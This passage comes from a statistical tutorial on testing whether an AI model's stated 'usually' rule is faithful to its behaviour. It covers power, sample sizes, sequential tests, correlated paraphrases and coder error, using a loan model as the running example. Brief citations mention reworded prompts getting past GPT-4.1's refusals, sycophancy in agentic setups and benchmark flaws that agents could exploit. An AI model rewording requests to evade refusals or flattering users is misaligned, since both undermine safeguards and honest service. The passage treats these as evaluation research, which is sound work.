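Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from asking a yes-or-no question. *Pragmatic tolerance* had earlier let children and adults choose among three rewards. They gave sentences that were too weak a smaller reward than fully informative ones, but a bigger reward than false ones. These experiments tested "some" where "all" was true, so they apply to "usually" only by analogy, but they suggest that ordinary readers consider understatement a lesser fault than falsehood.

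A faithfulness test can follow that judgement by reporting understatement separately. If a model declined all 200 applicants, the tester would mark the rule "supported, but overcautious" and publish the upper bound of 1.5% on the model's exception rate. "Refuted" should mean only that the model makes more exceptions than its rule allows. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell whether a model was stricter or more lenient than its rule.

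## How many cases must be tested?

Twenty applications are too few for a fair test of the loan model's rule. If "usually" allows 30% exceptions and the model actually breaks the rule in half of cases, a 20-case test has only a 59% chance of refuting it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 39 cases, or 141 if the true exception rate is 40%. The number of cases needed depends mostly on how large an excess over the allowed rate the tester wants to detect.

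### Choosing the excess worth detecting

To find the power of a test, the tester takes the critical count c for the allowance and adds up the binomial probabilities of c or more exceptions at the true exception rate p:

power = sum, for i from c to n, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

At a 30% allowance, the exact test's critical counts give these powers:

| True exception rate | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases |
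|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.87 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The loan model's observed counterexample rate was 35%. If its long-run rate is also 35%, a rule that allows 30% counterexamples is false, but testing even 100 applications would probably not show this. A tester would need 549 applications for an 80% chance of showing it. Few applicants would care about the difference between 30% and 35%, so a tester could reasonably decide to look only for rates of 50% or more. The tester should base that decision on what would mislead a reader and make it before seeing any results.

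Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, give an approximate formula for the number of cases. With a for the allowance and p for the true rate, it is:

n ≈ ((z₁ × √(a(1 − a)) + z₂ × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − a))²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power or 1.282 for 90%. The formula gives 35 cases for detecting a rate of 50% and 136 for 40%, slightly below the exact values of 39 and 141. Krishnamoorthy and Peng consider the formula unsatisfactory in some situations and suggest using its result as the starting point for an exact search.

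The formula divides by the excess and then squares, so halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of cases. The other choices matter less. For a true rate of 50%, raising the power from 80% to 90% increases the number from 39 to 53, and tightening the significance level from 5% to 1% increases it from 39 to 60. Corrections for testing many rules at once also tighten the level, so they require more cases too. The allowance has a modest effect. Detecting an excess of 20 percentage points takes 25 cases at a 10% allowance, 35 at 20%, 39 at 30% and 37 at 50%.

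### A planning table

*Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) gives exact sample sizes for early cancer trials, which test whether enough patients respond to a treatment to justify a larger trial. The same sample sizes apply when counting exceptions to a rule. To plan a test that could support the rule, the tester counts conforming cases instead, because showing that the exception rate is below 30% is the same as showing that the conformity rate is above 70%.

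| Allowance | True exception rate | Verdict sought | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | Refuted | 78 (13 or more) | 109 (17 or more) |
| 10% | 30% | Refuted | 25 (6 or more) | 33 (7 or more) |
| 20% | 40% | Refuted | 35 (12 or more) | 47 (15 or more) |
| 30% | 40% | Refuted | 141 (52 or more) | 193 (69 or more) |
| 30% | 50% | Refuted | 39 (17 or more) | 53 (22 or more) |
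| 50% | 70% | Refuted | 37 (24 or more) | 53 (33 or more) |
| 10% | 5% | Supported | 179 (11 or fewer) | 239 (16 or fewer) |
| 20% | 10% | Supported | 82 (10 or fewer) | 112 (15 or fewer) |
| 30% | 20% | Supported | 119 (27 or fewer) | 164 (39 or fewer) |
| 30% | 10% | Supported | 28 (4 or fewer) | 37 (6 or fewer) |
| 50% | 30% | Supported | 37 (13 or fewer) | 53 (20 or fewer) |

Each number in brackets is the count of exceptions that produces the verdict. All of the figures assume independent cases, and correlated cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

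Nine cases without an exception are enough to support a rule that allows exceptions up to 30% of the time, but a tester should plan for more. A model that makes exceptions 10% of the time, well within the rule, has only a 39% chance of getting through nine cases without one. With 28 cases, the results can include up to four exceptions and still support the rule, so that model has a better chance of passing.

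A'Hern also offers a quick way to check a plan. The critical share must lie between the two rates the test is meant to separate. One published trial design, meant to distinguish a 75% success rate from a 60% one, required 91 successes in 98 patients. That is 93%, which is above both rates, so the figure must be wrong.

### Why one more case can lower the power

With 39 cases and a 30% allowance, the critical count is 17 and the test detects a true exception rate of 50% with a power of 0.83. Adding a fortieth case lowers the power to 0.79, because 17 exceptions in 40 are no longer improbable enough at the 5% level and the critical count rises to 18. The model now has to produce one more exception with only one more case. A forty-first case leaves the critical count at 18 and brings the power back to 0.83.

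A graph of power against the number of cases therefore has a sawtooth shape. For refutation, power climbs gradually and drops sharply whenever the critical count goes up. For support, it falls gradually and jumps whenever the critical count goes up, because the rule is then allowed one more exception. An example in the manual for the statistics software SAS tests whether an airline's share of late flights has fallen from 30% to 20%, which is the same calculation as supporting a 30% allowance when the true rate is 20%. The power is 0.804 with 119 flights, falls to 0.762 with 122 and recovers to 0.812 with 123. It stays above 0.8 only from 130 flights onwards.

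The jumps occur at the same numbers of cases whatever the true rate is, so a tester can pick a favourable number without knowing that rate. But the power depends heavily on the true rate. With 119 flights, the power is about 0.92 if the true rate is 18% and 0.62 if it is 22%. A test planned for 80% power has that power only if the tester guessed the true rate correctly.

Switching to Wilson's method doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. Krishnamoorthy and Peng compared it with the exact test for one-sided questions and found that Wilson's method has more power only at sample sizes where its risk of a false refutation exceeds the stated level. At other sample sizes, the two tests have the same power.

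### Two power analyses from 2026

Studies of explanations have reached very different answers about how many cases are enough. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found 100 cases far too few. To test whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reaches its answer, they gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Some researchers score only problems the model originally answered correctly, so Pan and Pan measured how much that restriction raises the faithfulness score.

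In a pilot with 100 problems, the restriction raised the score of the model GLM-5.3 by 8.8 percentage points. In simulations, the power to detect a gap of that size was 25%, and reaching 80% power took about 400 problems. A later run of 1,000 problems showed a clear gap of 7.4 points.

The pilot was a poor guide for another model, DeepSeek-v4-flash. The pilot's gap of 3.8 points implied a need for about 1,800 problems, but a run of 300 produced a gap of 6.0 points, which was just significant. Even for GLM-5.3, the pilot's 95% interval ran from −1.5 to 19.1 points. A sample size based on such an estimate could easily be several times too large or too small, which is another reason to base it on the smallest excess that matters.

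By contrast, 30 cases were usually enough in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated systems such as a gas and a computer chip, and paired each with a simpler model known to explain it and with deliberately broken versions of that explanation. They then intervened on parts of each system and measured how far its behaviour departed from what each explanation implied. For most systems, these measures distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones nearly 100% of the time within 30 interventions. The gas simulation needed more interventions because its scores varied more.

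The difference is partly due to the size of the effect. Pan and Pan were looking for a gap of a few points, while many of the broken explanations failed badly. Pan and Pan also had to compare two estimated shares, each with its own sampling error. Testing a single rate against a fixed allowance takes fewer cases, and the formula above gives about 175 for detecting an excess of 8.8 points over 30%.

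The more important difference is that a valid explanation in the simulations should produce almost no errors, so a few clear failures can expose a bad one. Méloux and colleagues showed this with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, built to rank the numbers in a list. Their wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in one in ten lists of ten numbers. To detect the error with 95% power, they needed about 2.5 times as many interventions as there were numbers in the list. In general, the number of tests needed to expose an explanation that is wrong on a share p of inputs is proportional to 1/p.

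If a model makes exceptions to an "always" rule 10% of the time, 16 cases give an 80% chance of seeing at least one. If a "usually" rule allows exceptions 30% of the time and the model makes them 40% of the time, the tester needs 141 cases for the same chance of detecting the excess, because some exceptions are expected and only too many of them count against the rule.

Pooled results can have high statistical power even when the individual results do not. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, reports power above 0.99 for its main comparison, which combined six models with 1,200 responses per group, but between 0.42 and 0.80 for individual models. Likewise, a tester who pools results for several stated rules may learn that the explainer breaks them too often on average, but not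 which rules are false.

A tester can also look for more informative cases. Kaur considers a red-teaming procedure that would draw out harmful behaviour 90% of the time if a model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. One clean run of that procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean ordinary prompts provide for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. This approach is harder to apply to a "usually" rule, because the exception rate among applicants whom the model is especially likely to approve is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary applicants.

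### Testing one case at a time

If the loan model approved the first six applicants, submitting 33 more before drawing a conclusion would seem wasteful. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The tester chooses two exception rates, here 30% and 50%, and tracks a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the results so far are at 50% than at 30%. The ratio starts at 1. Each exception multiplies it by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each conforming case multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

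The stopping points depend on the two error rates that the tester will accept. Auburn University's *Sequential Acceptance Testing* describes the resulting boundaries as approximate. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of refuting a rule at its allowance and a 20% risk of missing a model with a 50% exception rate:

refute if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.20) ÷ 0.05 = 16

stop in the rule's favour if it falls to 0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.05) = 0.21

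Six exceptions in a row raise the ratio to 21.4 and refute the rule, while five raise it only to 12.9. Five conforming cases in a row lower it to 0.19 and end the test in the rule's favour. After the loan model's seven approvals and 13 refusals, the ratio is 0.45, so the tester would continue unless the results had come in an order that ended the test earlier. Three more refusals in a row would end it in the rule's favour, but it would take seven more approvals in a row to refute the rule.

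By Wald's approximation, this test takes an average of about 22 cases if the true rate is 50% and 16 if it is 30%, compared with 39 for the fixed plan. The actual averages are slightly higher because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. Some runs take much longer, especially if the true rate is near 40%, where the ratio drifts towards neither boundary.

Rules that allow fewer exceptions take more cases to accept. The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* tabulates tests with error rates of 5% and 10%. When the test must distinguish a 1% exception rate from a 5% one, two exceptions in a row are enough to refute the rule, but accepting it takes at least 55 cases, even if all of them conform.

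"In the rule's favour" is a weaker verdict than "supported". A model with an exception rate of exactly 30% would decline five applicants in a row 17% of the time, so five refusals can't show that a model's rate is below 30%. They show only that 30% fits the results much better than 50%. The tester should report the rule as not refuted and run the test for support separately.

### Looking at the results early

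Calculating the ordinary p-value after every case and stopping once it drops to 5% is simpler but produces far too many false refutations. At a 30% allowance, the tester could stop after three exceptions in three cases, four in five, five in seven, and so on up to ten in 20. Each of these results has a probability of 5% or less, but each look adds another chance of an unlucky run. For a model exactly at its allowance, the chance of a false refutation within the first 20 cases is 11.2%, compared with 4.8% for a single look at the end. With no limit on the number of cases, it would approach 100%.

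*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) classifies this kind of adaptive stopping as p-hacking, though it can happen without any intent to deceive. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that researchers routinely stop paid model evaluations early because the budget runs out, the provider withdraws the model or the interim results look clear. Adding 20 more cases because the first 20 were inconclusive causes the same problem.

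A tester who refutes the rule only when a likelihood ratio reaches 20 can check the ratio after every case and stop at any time, while keeping the risk of a false refutation at or below 5%. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on exceptions. Each exception multiplies the money by 1.67, and each conforming case multiplies it by 0.71. If the exception rate is exactly 30%, the average factor is 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the gambler tends to lose. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20.

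Statisticians call such a running total an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses one to evaluate language models and states the general rule of rejecting when the total reaches 1 divided by the significance level, which is 20 at the 5% level. Wald's boundary of 16 is therefore slightly too low for a strict 5% guarantee.

In exchange for this freedom, the gambler needs more evidence. After 20 cases, the gambler needs 12 exceptions to have reached $20, whereas the fixed test refutes the rule at ten. The loan model's seven exceptions would have left the gambler with 45 cents. Supporting the rule also takes more cases. A tester who bets on a 10% exception rate against the 30% allowance needs 12 conforming cases in a row, compared with nine in a fixed test.

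The tester must also choose each bet before seeing the results it applies to, and a bad choice can make the test fail. If the true rate is 40%, the gains and losses from a bet designed for 50% roughly cancel, so the test might take a very long time to reject a rule that is well over its allowance. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, deal with this by spreading the stake over several sizes of bet. Their method for testing whether a probability is at most some value q would suit the loan rule, with q set to 0.3. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) instead adjusts the bet for each new batch to the rate observed in earlier batches. It also stops testing when the total falls to 0.05, since more cases are then unlikely to change the outcome. If the total is still between 0.05 and 20 when the planned cases run out, the researchers can add more without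 raising the risk of a false positive.

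## What if the cases are unrepresentative, correlated or miscounted?

The binomial calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the rule covers, that they are independent, and that the tester counted the exceptions correctly. Real tests often break these assumptions, and the resulting error can be much larger than the difference between statistical methods. For instance, if most of the loan model's seven exceptions came from a rare kind of applicant, its exception rate among real applicants could be about 9% instead of 35%.

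### Seven exceptions among the self-employed

Suppose that eight of the 20 applicants were self-employed and that all seven approvals went to them. The model declined the other 12. The tester had included many self-employed people on purpose, because their irregular incomes make them hard to assess, but only 10% of real applicants with a missed payment are self-employed. Reweighting gives each group the share it has in reality:

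reweighted exception rate = 0.10 × 7/8 + 0.90 × 0/12 = 8.75%

A larger test with the same mix of applicants would not have fixed this. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing AI for driverless trains, Wiesbrock (2026) describes an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. For Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the correct accuracy is 90.7%.

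The reweighted loan figure is fragile because 12 applicants carry 90% of the weight. If the model had approved one of them, the estimate would have risen from 8.75% to 16.25%. With no exceptions in 12 cases, the 95% upper bound on that group's exception rate is 22.1%. At that bound, the overall exception rate would be at most 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.221, or 29.9%, even if the model approved every self-employed applicant.

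That is just under the main allowance of 30%, so reweighting would move the rule from undecided to supported. But few testers know the make-up of their population to within a percentage point, and if the self-employed made up 11% of real applicants instead of 10%, the bound would be 30.7% and the rule would be undecided again.

The bound also holds only if the tester decided to split the applicants by employment before seeing the results. Someone who searches afterwards can usually find a way to divide 20 people that leaves one large group without exceptions.

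Wiesbrock's criterion is to keep dividing the cases until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each group. He concedes that this is hardly possible in practice, but argues that a rough model of the population is still better than none. With 20 cases, the data can support about two groups at most.

### A condition the rule leaves out

If employment made no difference to the model, the chance that all seven exceptions would fall among those eight applicants would be 8 in 77,520, or about one in 9,700. Even a tester who had compared fifty ways of picking out eight applicants would find a cluster this tight by chance less than 1% of the time. The model almost certainly responds to self-employment or to something associated with it, such as larger savings.

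A better rule might therefore be "I usually decline applicants with a missed payment, unless they are self-employed." Twelve refusals in 12 cases would be enough to support this rule at a 30% allowance, which requires nine cases without a counterexample. However, the tester wrote the rule to fit these results, so it needs a test on new applicants.

The missing condition matters even if the original rule passes. A self-employed applicant who reads the rule will expect a refusal, but the model approved seven of the eight people like her.

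### Should the rule face ordinary cases or hard ones?

One reason to test ordinary applicants is that "usually" describes cases in the proportions in which they occur. A tester who is free to choose the cases can refute almost any rule that has a real exception. For example, the model declines about nine in ten real applicants, but at the observed rate it would approve 17 or 18 of 20 self-employed applicants. That would be enough to refute the rule even if "usually" means only "more than half".

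Artificial cases can also be unrealistic. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier faithfulness tests that insert random words or let a language model edit the question freely. When they applied one of these methods to breast-cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patient records. They drew their own comparison cases from real datasets, which keeps each case plausible, but they required a mix of correct answers, so the cases do not occur in natural proportions.

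Ordinary cases, by contrast, can make a rule look better than it is. Many applicants with a missed payment also have low incomes or heavy debts, and the lender would decline them anyway. The explanation is most useful in the hard cases, where the outcome is in doubt. The population can also change. If a recession raised the self-employed share to 30%, the loan model's estimated exception rate would triple to 26% without any change in the model.

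For some rules, hard cases are common in ordinary use. In Mittal's audit of safety policies, GPT-4.1 refused reworded prompts far less often than the originals. People who want harmful output will keep rewording a request until something works, so the reworded prompts may be closer to the requests the model gets in use.

It seems fairest to start with the population the rule names. The loan rule is about applicants, so before calling it refuted, a tester should show that it has too many exceptions in the real mix of applicants. Hard cases are better for finding conditions the rule leaves out. The tester should also publish the exception rate for each group next to the overall verdict, because otherwise a lender could use a good average to hide a group it treats differently.

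Sometimes there is no natural population of cases to sample from. For example, nobody knows how often a self-driving car will have to choose between four men and four women, so a verdict on a rule about such dilemmas applies only to the kind of dilemma tested. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of questions, and notes that evaluators often don't say which they mean.

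### Paraphrases are not new cases

Collecting 100 different applications is hard work, so a tester might write 20 and make five versions of each. If the model approves one version, it will probably approve the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new applicant would.

To see how much less, score each case 1 if it is an exception and 0 if it is not. The variance of one score is v = p(1 − p), where p is the exception rate. If m versions of a scenario were independent, the variance of their total would be m × v. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ × v:

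variance of the total = m × v + m(m − 1) × ρ × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. With m = 5 versions and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 applications are as informative as about 33 independent ones.

| Versions of each of 20 scenarios | Total cases | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.9 |
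|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| 5 | 100 | 71 | 33 | 22 |
| 10 | 200 | 105 | 36 | 22 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 169 | 39 | 22 |

The effective number cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 scenarios count as at most 40 independent cases, however many times they are reworded. At the same correlation, the 450 original prompts behind most of Mittal's 47,496 observations would count as at most 900 independent cases per model.

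Ignoring correlation between cases leads to more false refutations. With 100 independent cases and a 30% allowance for counterexamples, the critical count is 39, and a model whose true counterexample rate is exactly 30% reaches it 3.4% of the time. If the 100 cases are five versions each of 20 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same scenario, the same model reaches 39 roughly 14% of the time.

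A tester could instead run the exact test as if there were 33 cases, which would require exceptions in about 45% of them. Kaur warns that this is only approximate, because the design effect corrects the variance but doesn't make correlated data binomial. It is safer to pick one version of each scenario at random and run the exact test on those 20. This discards some information but restores the guarantee against false refutations.

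Correlation between cases can make a study's effective sample much smaller than its raw count. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each row of data separately would have made the sample look more than a hundred times larger.

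Sometimes the dependence is less obvious. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) grouped benchmark questions by meaning and found that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent questions than their length suggests.

A tester also has to count exceptions and cases in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts with a response worse than a fixed refusal. The rate is 4/328, or 1.2% of prompts. Dividing by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is wrong because the four are prompts.

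### Running the same case again

Repeated runs of one application are correlated for the same reason paraphrases are. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations between runs of about 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the type of question. At a correlation of 0.5, 64 runs of one question provide about as much information as two independent cases.

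When the number of runs is limited, adding new cases is therefore better than repeating old ones. In one calculation by Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 questions four times each gave a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. Their paper also gives a simpler formula for the standard error, which divides by the total number of runs. This formula is correct only if runs of the same question are uncorrelated. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, its result would be too small by a factor of nearly six.

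Repetition does help show whether a particular exception is stable. If the loan model approves the same applicant in 19 of 20 runs, the approval was not a fluke, but those 19 approvals are still evidence about only one applicant.

Repeated trials are harder to interpret with a person than with a model. A model that answers in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier answers, so only the shared application links one run to the next. A loan officer who sees the same file twice may remember the first decision and repeat it for consistency, or may be careless by the fortieth file. The order of the cases then matters, and a single correlation can't describe the results. A tester can disguise the repeats, space them out and vary their order between officers, but cannot ensure that an officer forgets the first decision. The same problem arises if a model answers all the cases in one long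 conversation.

### Methods for clustered cases

Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of independent questions favoured the Wilson and Bayesian intervals. The researchers also simulated grouped questions, such as several about one passage of text. They gave each group its own success rate, scattered around the model's overall rate, and checked how often different intervals contained the overall rate.

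In small tests, the normal approximation, the bootstrap, and the Wilson and exact intervals all missed the true rate too often, as did a corrected normal approximation that adds the covariance observed within each group. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups contained the true rate about as often as they should at every sample size, and they stayed close to that target when the researchers changed the distribution of true rates. The researchers' settings imply an average correlation of about 0.6 within groups, so the simpler methods should miss less often when clustering is milder.

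The model that worked is a beta-binomial. Each scenario has its own exception rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, and the number of exceptions within a scenario follows a binomial distribution with that scenario's rate. The spread of the Beta distribution determines how correlated the paraphrases of a scenario are, and it can be estimated from the data. Bowyer and colleagues publish about 25 lines of Python code for the model. For the loan model, the tester would enter the number of approvals and versions for each scenario and get the probability that the overall exception rate exceeds 30%.

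A generalised linear mixed model is more flexible because it gives each scenario its own shift in the log-odds of an exception and can also include features such as employment. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models partly because they also estimate how difficult each item is. In a faithfulness test, those estimates would show which scenarios produce the exceptions. But the results depend on specifying the model well, which is hard to check with 20 scenarios.

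*Who Gets Named* uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples prompts together with all their answers. This is reasonable with 120 prompts, but simulations by Bowyer and colleagues give reason to distrust it with 10 or 20.

### When the coder makes mistakes

The person or program that decides whether each response is an exception is called a coder. The job is easy if the loan model prints "approved" or "declined", and harder if it writes a letter that suggests reapplying with a guarantor. A coder's sensitivity is the share of real exceptions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of conforming cases that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how these determine the observed rate. For exceptions, the formula is:

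flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the true exception rate is 30%, a coder with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 30.5% of cases, because its missed exceptions nearly offset its false positives. At a true rate of 10% it flags 13.5%, and at 50% it flags 47.5%. The coder overstates the exception rate when the true rate is below a third, which makes the model look worse than it is, and understates it when the true rate is higher, which makes the model look better.

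*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same formula to the limit instead of the data. The tester calculates what share of cases the coder would flag if the model were exactly at its allowance, and then tests the flagged count against that share. For 100 independent cases and the coder above, the critical counts are:

| Allowance | Share flagged at the allowance | Critical count, perfect coder | Critical count, this coder |
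|---|---|---|---|
| 0% ("always") | 5% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 16 | 20 |
| 20% | 22% | 28 | 30 |
| 30% | 30.5% | 39 | 39 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 59 | 57 |

Coding errors barely affect a test of "usually" at the main allowance, but they can invalidate a test of "always". If the coder wrongly flags 2% of conforming cases, a model that never makes an exception has a 5.1% chance of getting five or more flags in 100 cases, so the tester needs six flags to refute "always" at the 5% level. Checking the flags by hand is much easier, since one verified exception refutes "always".

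The tester can also solve the formula for the true rate, a correction published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the coder above flagged seven of the 20 loan decisions, the corrected rate is 0.30/0.85, or 35.3%, almost the same as the raw 35%. If the coder instead caught every exception but wrongly flagged 15% of refusals, the corrected rate would be 23.5%. The corrected rate can be negative when the coder flags fewer cases than its usual number of false alarms, and the tester then reports zero.

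### How many clean transcripts are enough?

Missed exceptions matter most when the coder finds none. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used language models to search records of AI agents' work for signs of a faulty test, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. They calculated how many records a reviewer must read without finding a violation to rule out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence.

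A reviewer who catches every violation needs more than 59 records by their count, and one who misses half needs more than 119. The calculation adds sensitivity to the formula for clean cases, so n must satisfy (1 − sensitivity × rate)^n ≤ 0.05. Solving this exactly shows that 59 and 119 records are enough. The calculation assumes no false alarms, because someone checks every flag. For the loan rule at a 30% allowance, a coder who misses half of the exceptions would need 19 clean cases instead of nine.

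Mohl and colleagues call a miss rate of one half conservative, but the models they tested often missed more. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four types of flaw, and in five of the eight combinations the model caught fewer than half of the human-confirmed violations. The lowest sensitivity was 17%, and at that level a tester would need 351 clean records to rule out a 5% rate. Newer models may do better, but a tester should measure a coder's sensitivity before relying on a clean result.

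### The correction has errors of its own

A tester learns a coder's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of cases with trusted labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate that includes the sampling error in both figures:

variance = (f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁) ÷ (se + sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate in n cases, t is the corrected true rate, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real exceptions and conforming cases in the calibration set. Suppose the coder above flags 35 of 100 loan decisions. If we ignore coding errors, the 95% margin is about 9 percentage points either way. If we account for them, the margin grows to 12 points with 50 calibration cases of each kind and to 17 with ten of each kind.

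Adding test cases can't remove the error that comes from calibration. For a coder with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, Lee and colleagues calculate that an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 calibration cases, even with unlimited test data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the calibration set is small.

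Real exceptions may also be scarce. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 confirmed violations for a useful estimate of sensitivity, which means reading about 1,000 records if 10% contain violations. To reduce the work, they reviewed extra records that the models had flagged, then weighted each reviewed record by the number of similar records it represented. Like the reweighting for the self-employed applicants, this is fragile when a few records have most of the weight.

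The coder may also make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists under different kinds of pressure, and had an automatic scorer flag unsupported claims. On a balanced sample, the scorer agreed with a reference rater 92% of the time, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt type, this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the reference rater was itself a language model.

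Correcting for each prompt type separately did not solve the problem. Under one kind of pressure, the scorer found a rate of unsupported claims 11.3 percentage points higher than under a neutral prompt, while the reference rater found a rate 7.0 points higher. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but its interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to be useful.

Crayton's findings are relevant to the self-employed applicants, whose decision letters may be more complicated and easier to misread. Even with a false-alarm rate of one third, seven or more of eight refusals would be falsely flagged only 0.3% of the time. Coding errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole cluster, but they could easily explain one or two of the seven flags.

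Asking more models to code the cases helps less than one would expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models from seven families was worth about two independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

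For a test of 20 cases, people should read all the responses. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven language models was accurate enough to beat spending the same human effort on labelling the test cases directly. On an easier benchmark, a model was accurate enough.

### Human slips

Human coders make mistakes as well. Mohl and colleagues caution that their reviewers may have missed violations in long records, and that some judgements were subjective. The reviewers could also see the models' verdicts on the final test set, which may have biased their own grades towards those verdicts. A tester can reduce these problems by having two people code every response without seeing each other's answers.

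Rechecking only the seven flagged exceptions, and not the 13 refusals, biases the count in the explainer's favour, because it removes false exceptions but leaves missed ones in place.

The person being tested can also make mistakes. A loan officer who always means to decline these applicants might click the wrong button in 2% of cases. For an "always" rule, the calculation is the same as for the coder's false alarms, and it would take six approvals in 100 cases to show that slips at that rate don't explain them. For a "usually" rule with a 30% allowance, slips in 2% of cases, in either direction, would raise the expected rate only to 30.8%.

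Rereading the file can expose a coding error but not a slip by the officer, such as a wrong click, because the officer did approve the loan. The tester can return the case to the officer some weeks later. A different decision would suggest a slip, though the officer might also have changed their mind. A slip doesn't count as an exception if the rule is meant to describe the officer's policy, but it does if applicants use the rule to predict what will happen to them.

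## What happens when many rules are tested at once?

Suppose the lender publishes 40 rules about what its loan model "usually" does, and the model breaks each of them in exactly 30% of applicable cases, which is within every rule's allowance. A tester who checks each rule at the 5% level should still expect to refute about two (40 × 0.05), and has an 87% chance of refuting at least one (1 − 0.95^40). *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the same multiplication to get three expected false positives from 60 tests.

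Rules with exception rates well below the allowed maximum are much less likely to be falsely refuted, because the model seldom reaches the critical count of ten. If all 40 rules had exception rates of 25%, the chance of at least one false refutation would be 43%. At rates of 20%, it would be 10%. A real set of rules probably has a mixture of rates, so 87% is close to a worst case. But the tester has to plan for that case because the rates aren't known beforehand.

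### Three corrections applied to ten rules

This invented example shows how the usual corrections work on ten rules. The tester has 20 cases for each rule and allows 30% exceptions. Rule H is the loan rule with its seven approvals. The tester refutes a rule only if its p-value is small enough, and the last three columns give the limit under each correction.

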